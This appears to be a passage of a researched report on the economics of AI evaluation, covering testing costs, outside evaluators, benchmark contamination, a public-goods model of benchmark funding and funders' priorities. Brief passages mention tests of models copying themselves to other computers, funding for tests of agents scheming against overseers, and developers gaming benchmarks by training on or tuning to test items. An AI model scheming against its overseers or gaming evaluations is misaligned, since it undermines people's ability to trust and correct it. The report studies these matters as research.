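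Outsiders may eventually be able to check the figure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor measures such as this one. A separate figure for evaluation would be even more useful, but someone would have to decide where evaluation ends and training begins. During reinforcement learning, a developer runs something very like a benchmark thousands of times, and would presumably count all of it as training.

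### When testing costs more than training

Testing some smaller models may cost more than training them. EleutherAI, a research group, saved 154 copies of each of the 16 language models in its Pythia family at different stages of training. Researchers can use these 2,464 copies, called checkpoints, to study how a model's abilities develop. Hugging Face cites a finding that the cost of evaluating checkpoints "may even surpass" the cost of the original training.

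Testing can cost more than training because it is repeated. With 154 checkpoints to test, it becomes the larger expense once a single round costs more than 1/154, or 0.65%, of the training bill. A frontier model is far below that threshold. At $10,000 a round, about the price of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on Claude Fable 5, testing 154 checkpoints would cost $1.5 million, or 0.3% of a $500 million training run. Each round would have to cost over $3.2 million before testing cost more than training.

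Evaluation also costs more than training on The Well, a collection of physics and biology datasets, but for a different reason. Evaluating one model design takes 80 training runs at about $30 each, or $2,400 in total, which is 80 times the cost of training one model. Almost all of that money goes to training, so a researcher could reasonably count it as either training or evaluation.

The ratio can also rise just because a model was cheap to train, even if the evaluation is no more thorough. Denain and Wu's figures imply that MiniMax spent about $32 million on the final training runs for all its 2025 models. Building an $803,400 benchmark would cost 2.5% of that amount, but 0.16% of the cost of a single $500 million run.

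### How many models can outsiders test?

Evaluators also need staff, time and access, which money doesn't always buy. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has tested more than 30 models, or around ten a year. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes demanding tests, such as comparing models with PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology, and testing some of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers.

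Nobody seems to keep a matching count of all the models released each year. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by 2030. An institute that tested ten a year could probably keep up at the low end of that range but not at the high end. Firms such as Artificial Analysis already manage to cover hundreds of models because their public tests are mostly automatic.

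Some of the most informative work takes months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR used internal data the company provided over about 11 weeks, along with interviews with the company's staff. A team that did one such assessment at a time could finish four or five a year. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, the models improve as much at these tasks during an 11-week assessment as they used to in 22 weeks.

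More money wouldn't have solved METR's other problem, which was that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions and say that it had relied on redacted material, but readers can't check most of its reasoning.

There doesn't seem to be a public record of how many days outside testers get before each release. That time matters because results that arrive after a release can't affect the decision to release. Evaluators can save time by running hundreds of rollouts at once, but they can't speed up human review of the results nearly as much. Reviewers are also hard to hire. Hugging Face cites research showing that about 70% of AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

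HAL shows how much of the work falls on people. It had grown to 26,597 rollouts before the Princeton team stopped adding new models so it could focus on measuring reliability. In one of its last updates, the team ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of 45 scientific papers. The run cost $87. The automatic grader gave the agent 77.8%, but after people checked the grading by hand, the score rose to 95.5%, a difference of about eight papers, and the team declared the benchmark solved. An evaluator who had paid only for the run would have concluded that agents could still improve a lot on the benchmark.

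The pause isn't good evidence that HAL ran out of money. At its original prices, testing ten new models a year with eight repeats would cost about $360,000, although newer models would probably cost more. The team also had good scientific reasons to stop. Hugging Face reports that faults in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs on two of the benchmarks. More runs of the same kind would not have fixed those faults. Still, the leading agents on HAL all use models from 2025, so anyone choosing between the models of late 2026 needs another source.

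### What a low ratio means

A low ratio doesn't by itself prove that evaluation is underfunded, because the right amount to spend depends on what the results are worth. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its new model has a flaw that would cause $500 million of damage. A test costs $1 million and would catch the flaw half the time, and the developer would then fix it. Ignoring the cost of the fix, the test is worth

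1% × 50% × $500 million = $2.5 million

so the developer should buy it. A second, independent test that catches half of what the first one misses is worth $1.25 million, which still justifies the price. A third is worth only $625,000, so the developer should stop at two. It has then spent $2 million, which is 2% of a $100 million training run or 0.4% of a $500 million one. Both percentages are right, because the cost of training never entered the calculation. It matters only indirectly, in that expensive models tend to be more capable and so may be able to do more damage.

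If the developer would release the model whatever the test results, the tests are worth nothing to the developer. They could still be valuable to a government or a customer who might act on the results.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper, reaches a similar view of safety research more generally. It models a developer that can take extra computing for safety either from its customers or from capability research. The better source depends on how much is lost through delay, how much the extra safety work teaches, and how much customers value the services they lose. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, taking computing from customers early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The model doesn't treat evaluation separately, and its percentages depend heavily on the assumptions.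 But it suggests that a fixed rule such as "spend 5% on safety" could be far too low or wasteful, depending on the situation.

The low ratio does show that leading developers can afford much more testing. Running all nine HAL benchmarks eight times on one model would cost about $36,000 at the original prices, or 0.007% of a $500 million training run. Even thorough testing, which Cottier estimates might cost millions of dollars a year, would take a tiny fraction of their research budgets. A frontier developer may have good reasons to skip a useful test, such as a shortage of experts or a tight release date, but cost is rarely one of them. University groups have no such budgets, and comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost them more than $150,000.

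## Are benchmarks an underfunded public good?

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop non-payers from using it. Street lighting is an example, and people who benefit from it have little reason to pay for it voluntarily. Esposito and Zhang argue that a good benchmark for frontier models also becomes a public good once people treat it as a common standard, and that private organisations will therefore spend too little on it.

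How well this fits depends on which parts of a benchmark are public.

| Arrangement | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the owner keep non-payers out? |
|---|---|---|
| Open dataset | Not by copying it, but training on it can spoil it | No |
| Private items, public scores | Not by reading the scores, but each new test costs money and may reveal something about the items | From the items, but not from the scores |
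| Private test sold to one buyer | Usually not, but the buyer may pay for nobody else to have it | Yes |

The argument that benchmarks are underfunded is strongest for open datasets and published scores. It is weak for a private test, such as one a bank buys from Vals to try models on the bank's own documents. The bank pays for the test and gets most of the benefit, so it has no obvious reason to spend too little.

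A benchmark can even become more valuable as more people use it, since readers learn more from a model's score when rival models have one too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks as devices for coordinating research. A test can't coordinate research if hardly anyone uses it, however good its questions are.

### How use wears out a benchmark

Contamination is the main reason to doubt that benchmarks are non-rival. A developer that trains on an open benchmark dataset makes the benchmark's scores less useful to everyone, and nobody can stop the developer from downloading the items.

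*Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a family of English and French language models, treats benchmark contamination as a game between developers. Each developer chooses how much benchmark data to train on. It gains if it uses more than its rivals do on average, but it risks getting caught and may end up with a model that is worse at other things. Suppose that contamination gives a developer an advantage of 3 over a clean rival and has a drawback of 1. If only one of two developers does it, that developer gains 2 and the other loses 3. If both do it, the advantages cancel out and each loses 1. Both would prefer that neither did it, but each is better off by 2 if it contaminates, whatever the other does. If the expected penalty raised the drawback above 3, neither would contaminate. Without such a penalty, an open benchmark is like a shared fishery, which anyone can use and too much use can ruin.

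Secrecy keeps test items out of training data, but a hidden test can still become less reliable with repeated use. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies developers who see only their scores and adjust their models in response. Each score reveals a little about the test's items, so a developer that keeps every change that raises its score will partly fit its model to those items, even if it never sees them.

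The damage depends on how much feedback the benchmark gives. With a single ranking, the number of items needed to keep the best score accurate grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If users can weight the benchmark's many criteria as they like, the number needed can, in the worst case, grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million would then require ten times as many items, compared with 1.5 times as many for a single ranking.

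Allouah and Duchi also tried to exploit this on four real language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random systems that sent each question to one of two existing models, then used the feedback to build a final system. When the feedback showed which systems were unbeaten across the tasks, in 95% of trials, on average, the final system came first on the reused items but not on a held-out set. When the feedback showed only new records for the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

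These were deliberate attacks, with 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks. Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than 100 contests on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, which found little sign of severe overfitting. Researchers who rebuilt well-known image benchmarks with fresh data found that scores changed but models' relative progress stayed much the same. Both studies date from 2019, so they are a poor guide to models trained on much of the public web. But Akhtar and colleagues also found no significant link between how often researchers cited a language benchmark and how saturated it was, after allowing for its age. Benchmarks can probably withstand heavy honest use, and they are rival mainly when developers train on them or tune their models to them.

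Keeping test items private doesn't always make scores more useful. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. Private holdouts narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, because they also changed which abilities earned credit. The researchers use the simulation to generate hypotheses, and it doesn't show what real customers would experience.

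### The model of Esposito and Zhang

Esposito and Zhang turn the argument for underfunding into a formal model. They write an AI model's published score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is its true quality, ξ is systematic bias (from contamination, for example) and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, which here means how well its items separate the best current models. The variance of the noise is σ²/B², where σ² is the variance of ε, so halving the validity doubles the typical random error.

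Suppose one model is truly 3 points better than another, there is no bias, and each score has a typical random error of 2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the better model gets the higher score about 86% of the time. If validity halves, the typical error becomes 4 points and that figure falls to 70%, so a buyer who trusted the ranking would choose the worse model about 30% of the time.

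A benchmark's validity is the weighted sum of its items' usefulness, and the earlier formula φ(θ − c)(1 − z) gives the usefulness of each item. Easy items become less useful as models improve, but the formula also implies that an item too hard for every model becomes more useful as models approach its level. FrontierMath could hardly separate models when the best of them solved 2% of its problems, and it became more informative as they improved. Later in the paper, Esposito and Zhang assume that better models always make validity decay faster, which fits an ageing benchmark better than a new one.

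Restoring the lost validity requires new items with a difficulty close to c, the capability of the best models. If C(θ) is the lowest cost of producing an item of difficulty θ, each replacement costs about C(c). This cost rises with capability if the first derivative, C′, is positive, and rises at an increasing rate if the second derivative, C″, is also positive. If C(θ) = θ², for example, items of difficulty 1, 2 and 3 cost 1, 4 and 9.

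The assumption that costs accelerate rests partly on pay data from micro1, which sells expert labour. The model also leaves out the possibility that better AI will make hard items cheaper to write or check. Wan and colleagues found that AI can write simple items cheaply, but nobody has shown that it can do the same for items at the frontier. Switching to a new test is also fairly cheap because, as *Deprecating Benchmarks* points out, evaluators can run it on existing models without retraining them.

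### Why a private producer spends too little

The last part of the model covers how much someone will invest in validity. Let I be the amount invested and V(B) the value to society of a benchmark with validity B. Esposito and Zhang reuse the letter C, writing C(I) for the cost of the investment. Society does best when V(B) − C(I) is as large as possible.

Investing slightly more raises validity by ∂B/∂I per unit of investment, and each unit of validity is worth V′(B). The chain rule gives the extra value as the product of the two. Society should keep investing until this equals the extra cost, C′(I):

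V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private producer receives only a share of the value, α, which lies between 0 and 1. It maximises αV(B) − C(I) and stops when

αV′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

At any level of investment, the producer gains less from an extra unit than society does. If returns diminish and the cost of each extra unit doesn't fall, the producer will stop investing too early.

For example, suppose investing I in a benchmark creates value of 20√I, with both measured in units of $10,000. One more unit of investment adds 10/√I to the value and costs 1, so the best investment for society is 100 units, or $1 million. A producer that captures one fifth of the value receives 4√I. One more unit of investment adds only 2/√I to what it receives, so it invests 4 units, or $40,000.

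| Investment | Value to society | Value minus cost | Producer's gain from a one-fifth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 25 | 100 | 75 | −5 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | −60 |

The producer invests 4% of the ideal amount, but society still gets 36% of the greatest possible net benefit because the first dollars do the most good.

The gap can remain even when more developers benefit. If five developers each capture a fifth of the value, together they capture all of it. But once their total investment reaches 4, none gains by adding more, and each would rather let the others pay. A donor who gave 4 could also end up replacing the producer's money without improving the benchmark.

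The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the assumptions. If the value were 100 times the natural logarithm of I, the ideal investment would still be 100, but the same producer would invest 20 instead of 4. Nobody has measured α for a real benchmark, and Esposito and Zhang list it as a question for future research. Their model also describes a private producer acting alone, while donors and governments already pay for many benchmarks, so it can't establish whether total spending is too low.

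### Rewards for publishing

The model assumes that producers benefit only from a share of the benchmark's social value. Developers and academics also have reasons to publish benchmarks regardless of that value.

A developer can use a benchmark to draw other researchers to a problem it cares about. Dave and colleagues argue that lasting benchmarks such as MMLU and HELM defined what counted as progress and guided later research. Benchmarks can also bring publicity. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers often introduce one alongside a new model. If the model becomes popular, the benchmark may become a standard, even if its builders never expected it to.

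Academics get citations for their benchmarks. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) studied 134 open benchmarks, whose citations topped 75,000 in 2024. Influence, measured from citations and GitHub stars, was very unevenly spread across institutions, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89 (0 means equal shares and 1 means that one institution has everything). This figure is approximate because the researchers used a language model to identify each author's employer.

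These rewards could make up for a low α. In the example, if the producer also gained 16√I in prestige, its total benefit would be 20√I and it would invest the ideal 100. But this works only if prestige rises with the benchmark's validity. If the producer gets most of the credit at publication, it has little reason to maintain the benchmark afterwards.

Citations do seem to reward prominent authors more than clean, well-maintained code. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language-model safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same topics. The benchmark papers had more GitHub stars but no more citations. Among the benchmarks, citations were strongly correlated (0.73) with the most prominent author's h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. Benchmarks whose code ran as supplied also had more citations than those with no code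 available. Cleaner code and more frequent maintenance made no detectable difference to citations.

Suppose an author could spend three hours fixing a benchmark's code and save 50 research teams an hour each. The fix would save 47 hours overall, but the author would probably gain nothing from it. This is a small example of the underinvestment problem, which arises even when the original grant was generous.

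### Many benchmarks, uneven quality

There is no sign of a general shortage of benchmarks. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that benchmark papers made up 10% of its sample of AI papers in 2022 and 18% in the part of 2025 it covered. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) covers 672 benchmarks for programming alone, at least 205 of which lacked repeated experiments.

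Many benchmarks get little use. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 416 candidate benchmarks in developers' reports on 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only 158 passed the researchers' checks, which included having scores for at least three of the models. The pattern is similar for AI models for satellite and other geographical data. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) counted 401 benchmarks across 152 papers, and most of the benchmarks were used in only one or two papers. About a third of the papers used none of the ten most popular benchmarks, which makes their results hard to compare.

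Even popular benchmarks can overlap. *BenchScope* (2026) examined the scores of 4,576 models on the six tests in Hugging Face's second Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the six scores amounted to only about 1.7 independent measurements. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. These figures probably overstate the overlap among the best models, because strong models beat weak ones on almost any test, which raises the correlations across the full group.

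Some of the unused benchmarks may be justified as part of the search for good ones. Builders can't know in advance which test will become a standard, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* notes that newcomers struggle against well-cited rivals. A failed benchmark can also teach other builders something. But launching so many benchmarks is much more wasteful if the same experts could have repaired a widely used test instead.

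The evidence for a shortage of valid benchmarks is stronger. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks. All the papers had passed peer review at selective conferences, so benchmarks published elsewhere may well be worse.

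Practitioners also complain more about the quality of benchmarks than about their number. *More than Marketing?*, a 2024 interview study, coded 76 mentions of problems with existing benchmarks, 35 of areas that needed more benchmarks, and 14 of areas that had enough. Some people do want new tests, particularly for uses that existing ones don't cover. One person could account for several mentions, so the counts don't show how many people held each view.

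### Abandoned and worn-out tests

Chu and colleagues had two researchers try to run each of the 31 safety benchmarks, allowing up to four hours for setup and debugging. Only 39% came with code that ran without changes. The most common problems were mismatched software versions and references to files that didn't exist. An author could fix most of these in an afternoon, so it seems more likely that nobody had a strong reason to do the work than that they lacked the money.

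Many safety benchmarks also appear to have gone unmaintained since publication. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 of them and classed the GitHub code of 137 (70%) and the Hugging Face datasets of 96 (49%) as stale. Solanke concludes that the field is fragmented rather than short of benchmarks. For example, benchmarks use similar names for measures that reward opposite behaviour, such as refusal rate, which should be high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones.

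The paper doesn't define "stale", though, and a finished set of questions may not need updating. Chu and colleagues found that benchmark authors updated their code more often than other researchers who published on the same topics. Benchmarks may therefore be better maintained than most research code, but still not maintained well enough for tests that people use for years.

Developers also keep reporting scores on tests that leave little room for improvement. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, 61 of the 117 models had scores on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest. Their average score, weighted toward stronger models, was about 89%. Only six models had scores on ZeroBench, where the average was about 14%, partly because ZeroBench requires a model to understand images, which some models can't do. Hard tests can also spread quickly. Humanity's Last Exam did, with scores for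 56 of the models and an average of about 38%. But the popularity of AIME suggests that paying for better tests won't guarantee that developers use them.

The evidence for a shortage of independent benchmarks is less direct, because none of these studies compares benchmarks by who paid for them. Esposito and Zhang predict a "dual market failure", in which companies produce too few independent tests and too many that flatter their own models. This would explain how trustworthy tests can be scarce even as hundreds of new tests appear. To check the prediction, researchers would need to add each benchmark's funder and owner to catalogues like Solanke's, then see whether funders' own models do unusually well on the benchmarks they paid for.

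## Do funders' priorities decide which abilities and risks get measured?

Funders clearly influence which benchmarks get built, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they decide what the whole field measures. A funder can exert influence in four ways:

- choosing the topic, for example by commissioning a test of mathematics
- setting eligibility rules, which exclude some projects however good they are
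- owning the items or restricting who sees them, as OpenAI does with FrontierMath
- attracting researchers who hope for a grant later, including some who never get one

Outsiders can sometimes read contracts and calls for proposals, but it is much harder to identify researchers who chose a topic because a grant seemed likely.

### Who could apply to Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy explained the rules of its 2023 call in unusual detail. It began with a disagreement among experts. Some thought agents would outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks couldn't settle the matter, because most of them asked self-contained questions. The few that tested agents mainly used games or simple errands, such as finding the nearest café to a library. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for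 tests that would help predict whether and when agents could:

- outperform or replace people in professions with a large share of all jobs
- cause destruction on a large scale, such as stealing billions of dollars or killing thousands of people
- greatly speed up research and development, especially in AI

Open Philanthropy gave priority to benchmarks with three properties. Tasks should resemble real work closely enough that a good score indicates a real ability. The hardest tasks should be so consequential that a sceptic would change their mind if an agent could do them. Scores should rise gradually as agents improve, so that people get some warning. To get these properties, it was willing to accept benchmarks with only ten or twenty tasks, and results that nobody could reproduce exactly.

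The excluded topics mostly follow from this aim. Open Philanthropy ruled out tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests because it wanted to know how well they perform when they don't refuse. It gave no separate reason for excluding values, ethics and fairness. But an unfair agent could replace an accountant as well as a fair one could, so a fairness score wouldn't have helped settle the disagreement.

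Open Philanthropy's exclusion of beneficial uses applied only to projects that would build something useful, such as a tool for doctors or better translation for less common languages. A benchmark of whether an agent could do part of a doctor's job could have qualified. Open Philanthropy also excluded randomised trials of AI's effects and surveys of expert opinion, which might have helped with the same disagreement but weren't benchmarks.

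Open Philanthropy's 2025 call covered benchmarks, the science of evaluation, and access for outside testers. By then, it was thinking about "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to act, perhaps by pausing training, if a model reaches a certain level of ability. How well such a promise works depends on how accurately the test measures that ability.

| | 2023 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
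| Main question | How soon will agents affect the world on a large scale? | Can tests support decisions about dangerous abilities? |
| Abilities to be tested | Professional work, research, large-scale harm | AI research, adapting to hostile environments, undermining human oversight, cyberattacks |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a professional | Days or more for a world-class expert |
| Work other than benchmarks | Not eligible | Science of evaluation, access for outside testers |
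| For-profit applicants | Eligible | Eligible, but held to a higher standard |

A benchmark of difficult accounting work would have suited the first call well. Under the benchmark part of the 2025 call, the applicant would have had to explain how an agent's accounting skill could contribute to a catastrophe. The 2025 call also came closer to a subject the first had excluded. Open Philanthropy now wanted to test whether agents could scheme against the people overseeing them, though it was still asking about their abilities rather than their values.

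Work on the science of evaluation was less restricted and could cover any ability, provided the lessons would carry over to dangerous ones. For example, an applicant could study how much a better scaffold raises an agent's score. Such research could also improve tests on subjects that Open Philanthropy would not fund directly.

### What other payers want

Developers mostly report tests of general ability. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. All five used MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, but only two used BBQ, a test for social bias. Developers have to pay to run a benchmark, so their choice of benchmarks is some evidence of their priorities, even if they didn't pay to create them.

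*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, combining ten interviews at organisations that build models with a review of published evaluations. One interviewee said that evaluations of social impact often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies worry about toxic output because it could damage their reputation, and that bias is less closely connected to that risk.

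The researchers scored 186 release reports from developers, along with studies by outside evaluators, from 0 to 3 for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so nearly all of those studies covered it, while developers' reports were counted even if they left the topic out.

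The average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Different companies released models in those two quarters, but the researchers also found declines within the same companies. Energy use could still be measured, so the developers had probably lost interest in reporting it, though they may still track it privately.

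Governments concentrate mostly on security threats, although South Korea has supported Nova-Math. They can also influence testing through the law, without paying for it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes how negotiators of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to other harms. The final list has four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It hardly mentions fundamental rights. A developer that signs the code has a reason to pay for tests of those four risks. The Commission is paying for somewhat broader coverage, because the EU's own tender includes sociotechnical risks as well as those four.

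Charities' priorities depend on their missions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building a benchmark that tests leading chatbots on the same questions every day. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists five things the charity will judge: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information is current, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. The charity planned its first report for mid-October 2026. The project would have been ineligible for both of Open Philanthropy's benchmark programmes, which required benchmarks to test AI agents, but an ordinary user may learn more from it about which chatbot to trust than from a test of cyberattacks.

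Commercial customers tend to pay for tests of their own work, on their own documents. A bank has no reason to test its model in Welsh unless it has Welsh-speaking customers, and it wouldn't normally pay to find out whether a model can help build a weapon. These choices make sense for a bank, but a field that relied on them would miss harms that fall mainly on people who aren't customers.

### Which kinds of work get tested

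Agent benchmarks focus heavily on programming. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to the US government's database of occupations. GPT-5 labelled a sample of 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US jobs. Agents could also attempt much of the work in management and law, which are highly digital (88% and 70%), but these fields made up only 1.4% and 0.3% of the examples.

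Funders can apparently broaden this coverage by asking for professional work. OpenAI's GDPval covers 11 of the 23 job families (47.8%) with only 220 tasks. TheAgentCompany, which Open Philanthropy probably helped to fund through its first call, covers seven, and SWE-bench covers three. Graham Neubig, who led TheAgentCompany, also co-wrote the study. GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, covers as many job families as GDPval, so a benchmark can be broad without being designed around occupations.

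Coverage also depends on how generously researchers count it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks to the database's 41 general work activities and found none for 17 of them, mostly physical and managerial. Wang and colleagues found tasks for 35 of the same 41 activities (85%) in a much smaller set of benchmarks. The financial-services study labelled whole benchmarks rather than individual tasks, which may account for much of the difference. Its count of 24 covered activities may still be too high, because it treats MMLU as covering "assisting and caring for others", and a model can pass an exam about nursing without being any use to a patient.

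Benchmark developers can reasonably choose tasks on grounds other than economic value. *JobBench* (2026) criticises GDPval and similar tests for concentrating on economic value, arguing that this encourages developers to replace workers. It instead tests the work experts say they would most like to hand over. An accountant, for example, might rather hand over chasing missing receipts than giving tax advice, even if the advice is worth more per hour.

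### Which risks get tested

Many safety benchmarks measure the subjects that Open Philanthropy excluded in 2023. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It classed 170 (81%) as testing only known risks with preset triggers, such as fixed prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards or templates that reveal bias. Another 33 tested for new examples of risks that researchers already expect, and only two tested for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated.

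Researchers have also built safety benchmarks for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found 40 from April 2023 to March 2026, a period that includes both of Open Philanthropy's calls. Open Philanthropy's eligibility rules didn't stop this work, but there might have been more of these benchmarks, or harder ones, if it had paid for them.

Prandi and colleagues had an AI model label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks using the categories in the EU code. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. On average, 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions were about the tendency to make things up.

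This tells us little about the field as a whole, because the six benchmarks were mostly general ones, such as MMLU and a test of common sense. The researchers left out specialised tests of cyberattacks and biology, including one that OpenAI and Anthropic both used. They also counted 115,700 questions from MMLU, although the test itself has only about 14,000. The rest appear to be mostly practice questions supplied for training. They usually treated a factual question as a test of whether a model makes things up, because the model might answer it wrongly.

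A year later, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks to cover all four risks in the code, so public tests of these risks do exist. That may not be enough items to judge the risk of a catastrophe, but part of the problem in 2025 was that developers' favourite benchmarks weren't designed to test for these risks.

### Languages and institutions

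*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) filtered 370,000 papers from 2021 to 2024 down to 2,024 with relevant benchmarks. It excluded benchmarks that were only in English, but English was still the most common language. China, India, Germany, Britain and the US together produced at least 40% of the benchmarks.

Smaller languages often have one benchmark or none. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 36% of the languages appeared in only one dataset. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) ranked languages by how many AI models support them. By rank 196, the estimated chance that a language had any benchmark had fallen below 50%.

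Translating English tests only partly fills the gap. Wu and colleagues found that scores on a benchmark written for Chinese had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgments of models, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated tests. A funder who wanted to know how well models serve Chinese speakers would do better to pay local authors to write a test.

Medical benchmarks are similarly concentrated. *InclusionMed* (2026) surveyed 388 benchmarks released between May 2023 and September 2026. The first-listed institution was American for 37% and Chinese for 32%, and 88% included English. Counting only the first-listed institution would credit a collaboration between Stanford and a hospital in Kenya to just one of them, so the survey could miss a good deal of work by partners in poorer countries.

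A few institutions have strongly influenced popular tests. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) studied 30 benchmark papers and found that 13 had co-authors from the Allen Institute for AI and eight had co-authors from the University of Washington. All but one of the benchmarks were in English only. In the 20 datasets whose content they analysed, most places mentioned were in North America and Western Europe.

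Kraft and colleagues couldn't test whether American authors wrote about what they knew, because too few of the papers described the people who wrote or labelled the items. These studies also mostly record where authors work rather than who paid them. An American foundation, for example, could fund a benchmark in Nairobi.

### Higher stakes and the choice of items

A developer has an extra reason to influence a benchmark, because its own models will compete on it. Esposito and Zhang add this to their model by letting a company change the weight of an item:

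ω = ω₀ + λℓa

Here ω₀ is the item's original weight, ℓ is the company's effort to influence the benchmark, λ is how easily the builders give way, and a is how much the item favours the company. A weight of zero leaves the item out, so the formula also covers which items to include. The company gains R(s) from its score s, and its effort costs κ(ℓ). It increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as the resulting higher score is worth.

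Suppose a model solves 80% of coding tasks and 60% of legal tasks. On a benchmark with 50 of each, it would score 70%. If the company persuades the builders to replace ten legal tasks with coding tasks, the score rises to 72% without anyone changing an answer or a grade.

If a point is worth $100,000 in extra sales, each replacement is worth $20,000. Suppose getting ℓ tasks replaced costs $1,000 × ℓ², so that each further replacement costs about $2,000 × ℓ. The company would then stop at ten replacements. If a point were worth $200,000, it would stop at 20. This illustrates Esposito and Zhang's result that the incentive to influence a benchmark grows with the rewards for a high score and with the builders' willingness to listen.

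The result describes an incentive, and the paper doesn't measure how often companies act on it. Rival companies might push in opposite directions and partly cancel out each other's influence. The paper's model also fits foundations badly, because they have no AI system of their own to promote.

Medicine has much better data on how sponsorship affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review (Lundh et al., 2017), combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical-device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall.

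The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, and they did better on one of them, keeping participants and staff from knowing who was getting which treatment. An AI benchmark could similarly have correct answers, clear documentation and working code, and still favour whoever paid for it.

The comparison with drug trials works best when a developer pays for a test that its own models will take, and less well when a foundation gives a grant to a university. A drug company can also choose a weak rival treatment for comparison, whereas anyone can run a public benchmark on any model they like. The review can't prove that sponsorship caused the difference, because companies may pay for a trial only when they already expect their drug to succeed.

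However, medicine has safeguards that AI evaluation mostly lacks, such as the mandatory disclosure and independent audits that Dave and colleagues mention. If sponsors can still influence results in medicine, they probably have some influence on AI benchmarks too.

### Other explanations for the gaps

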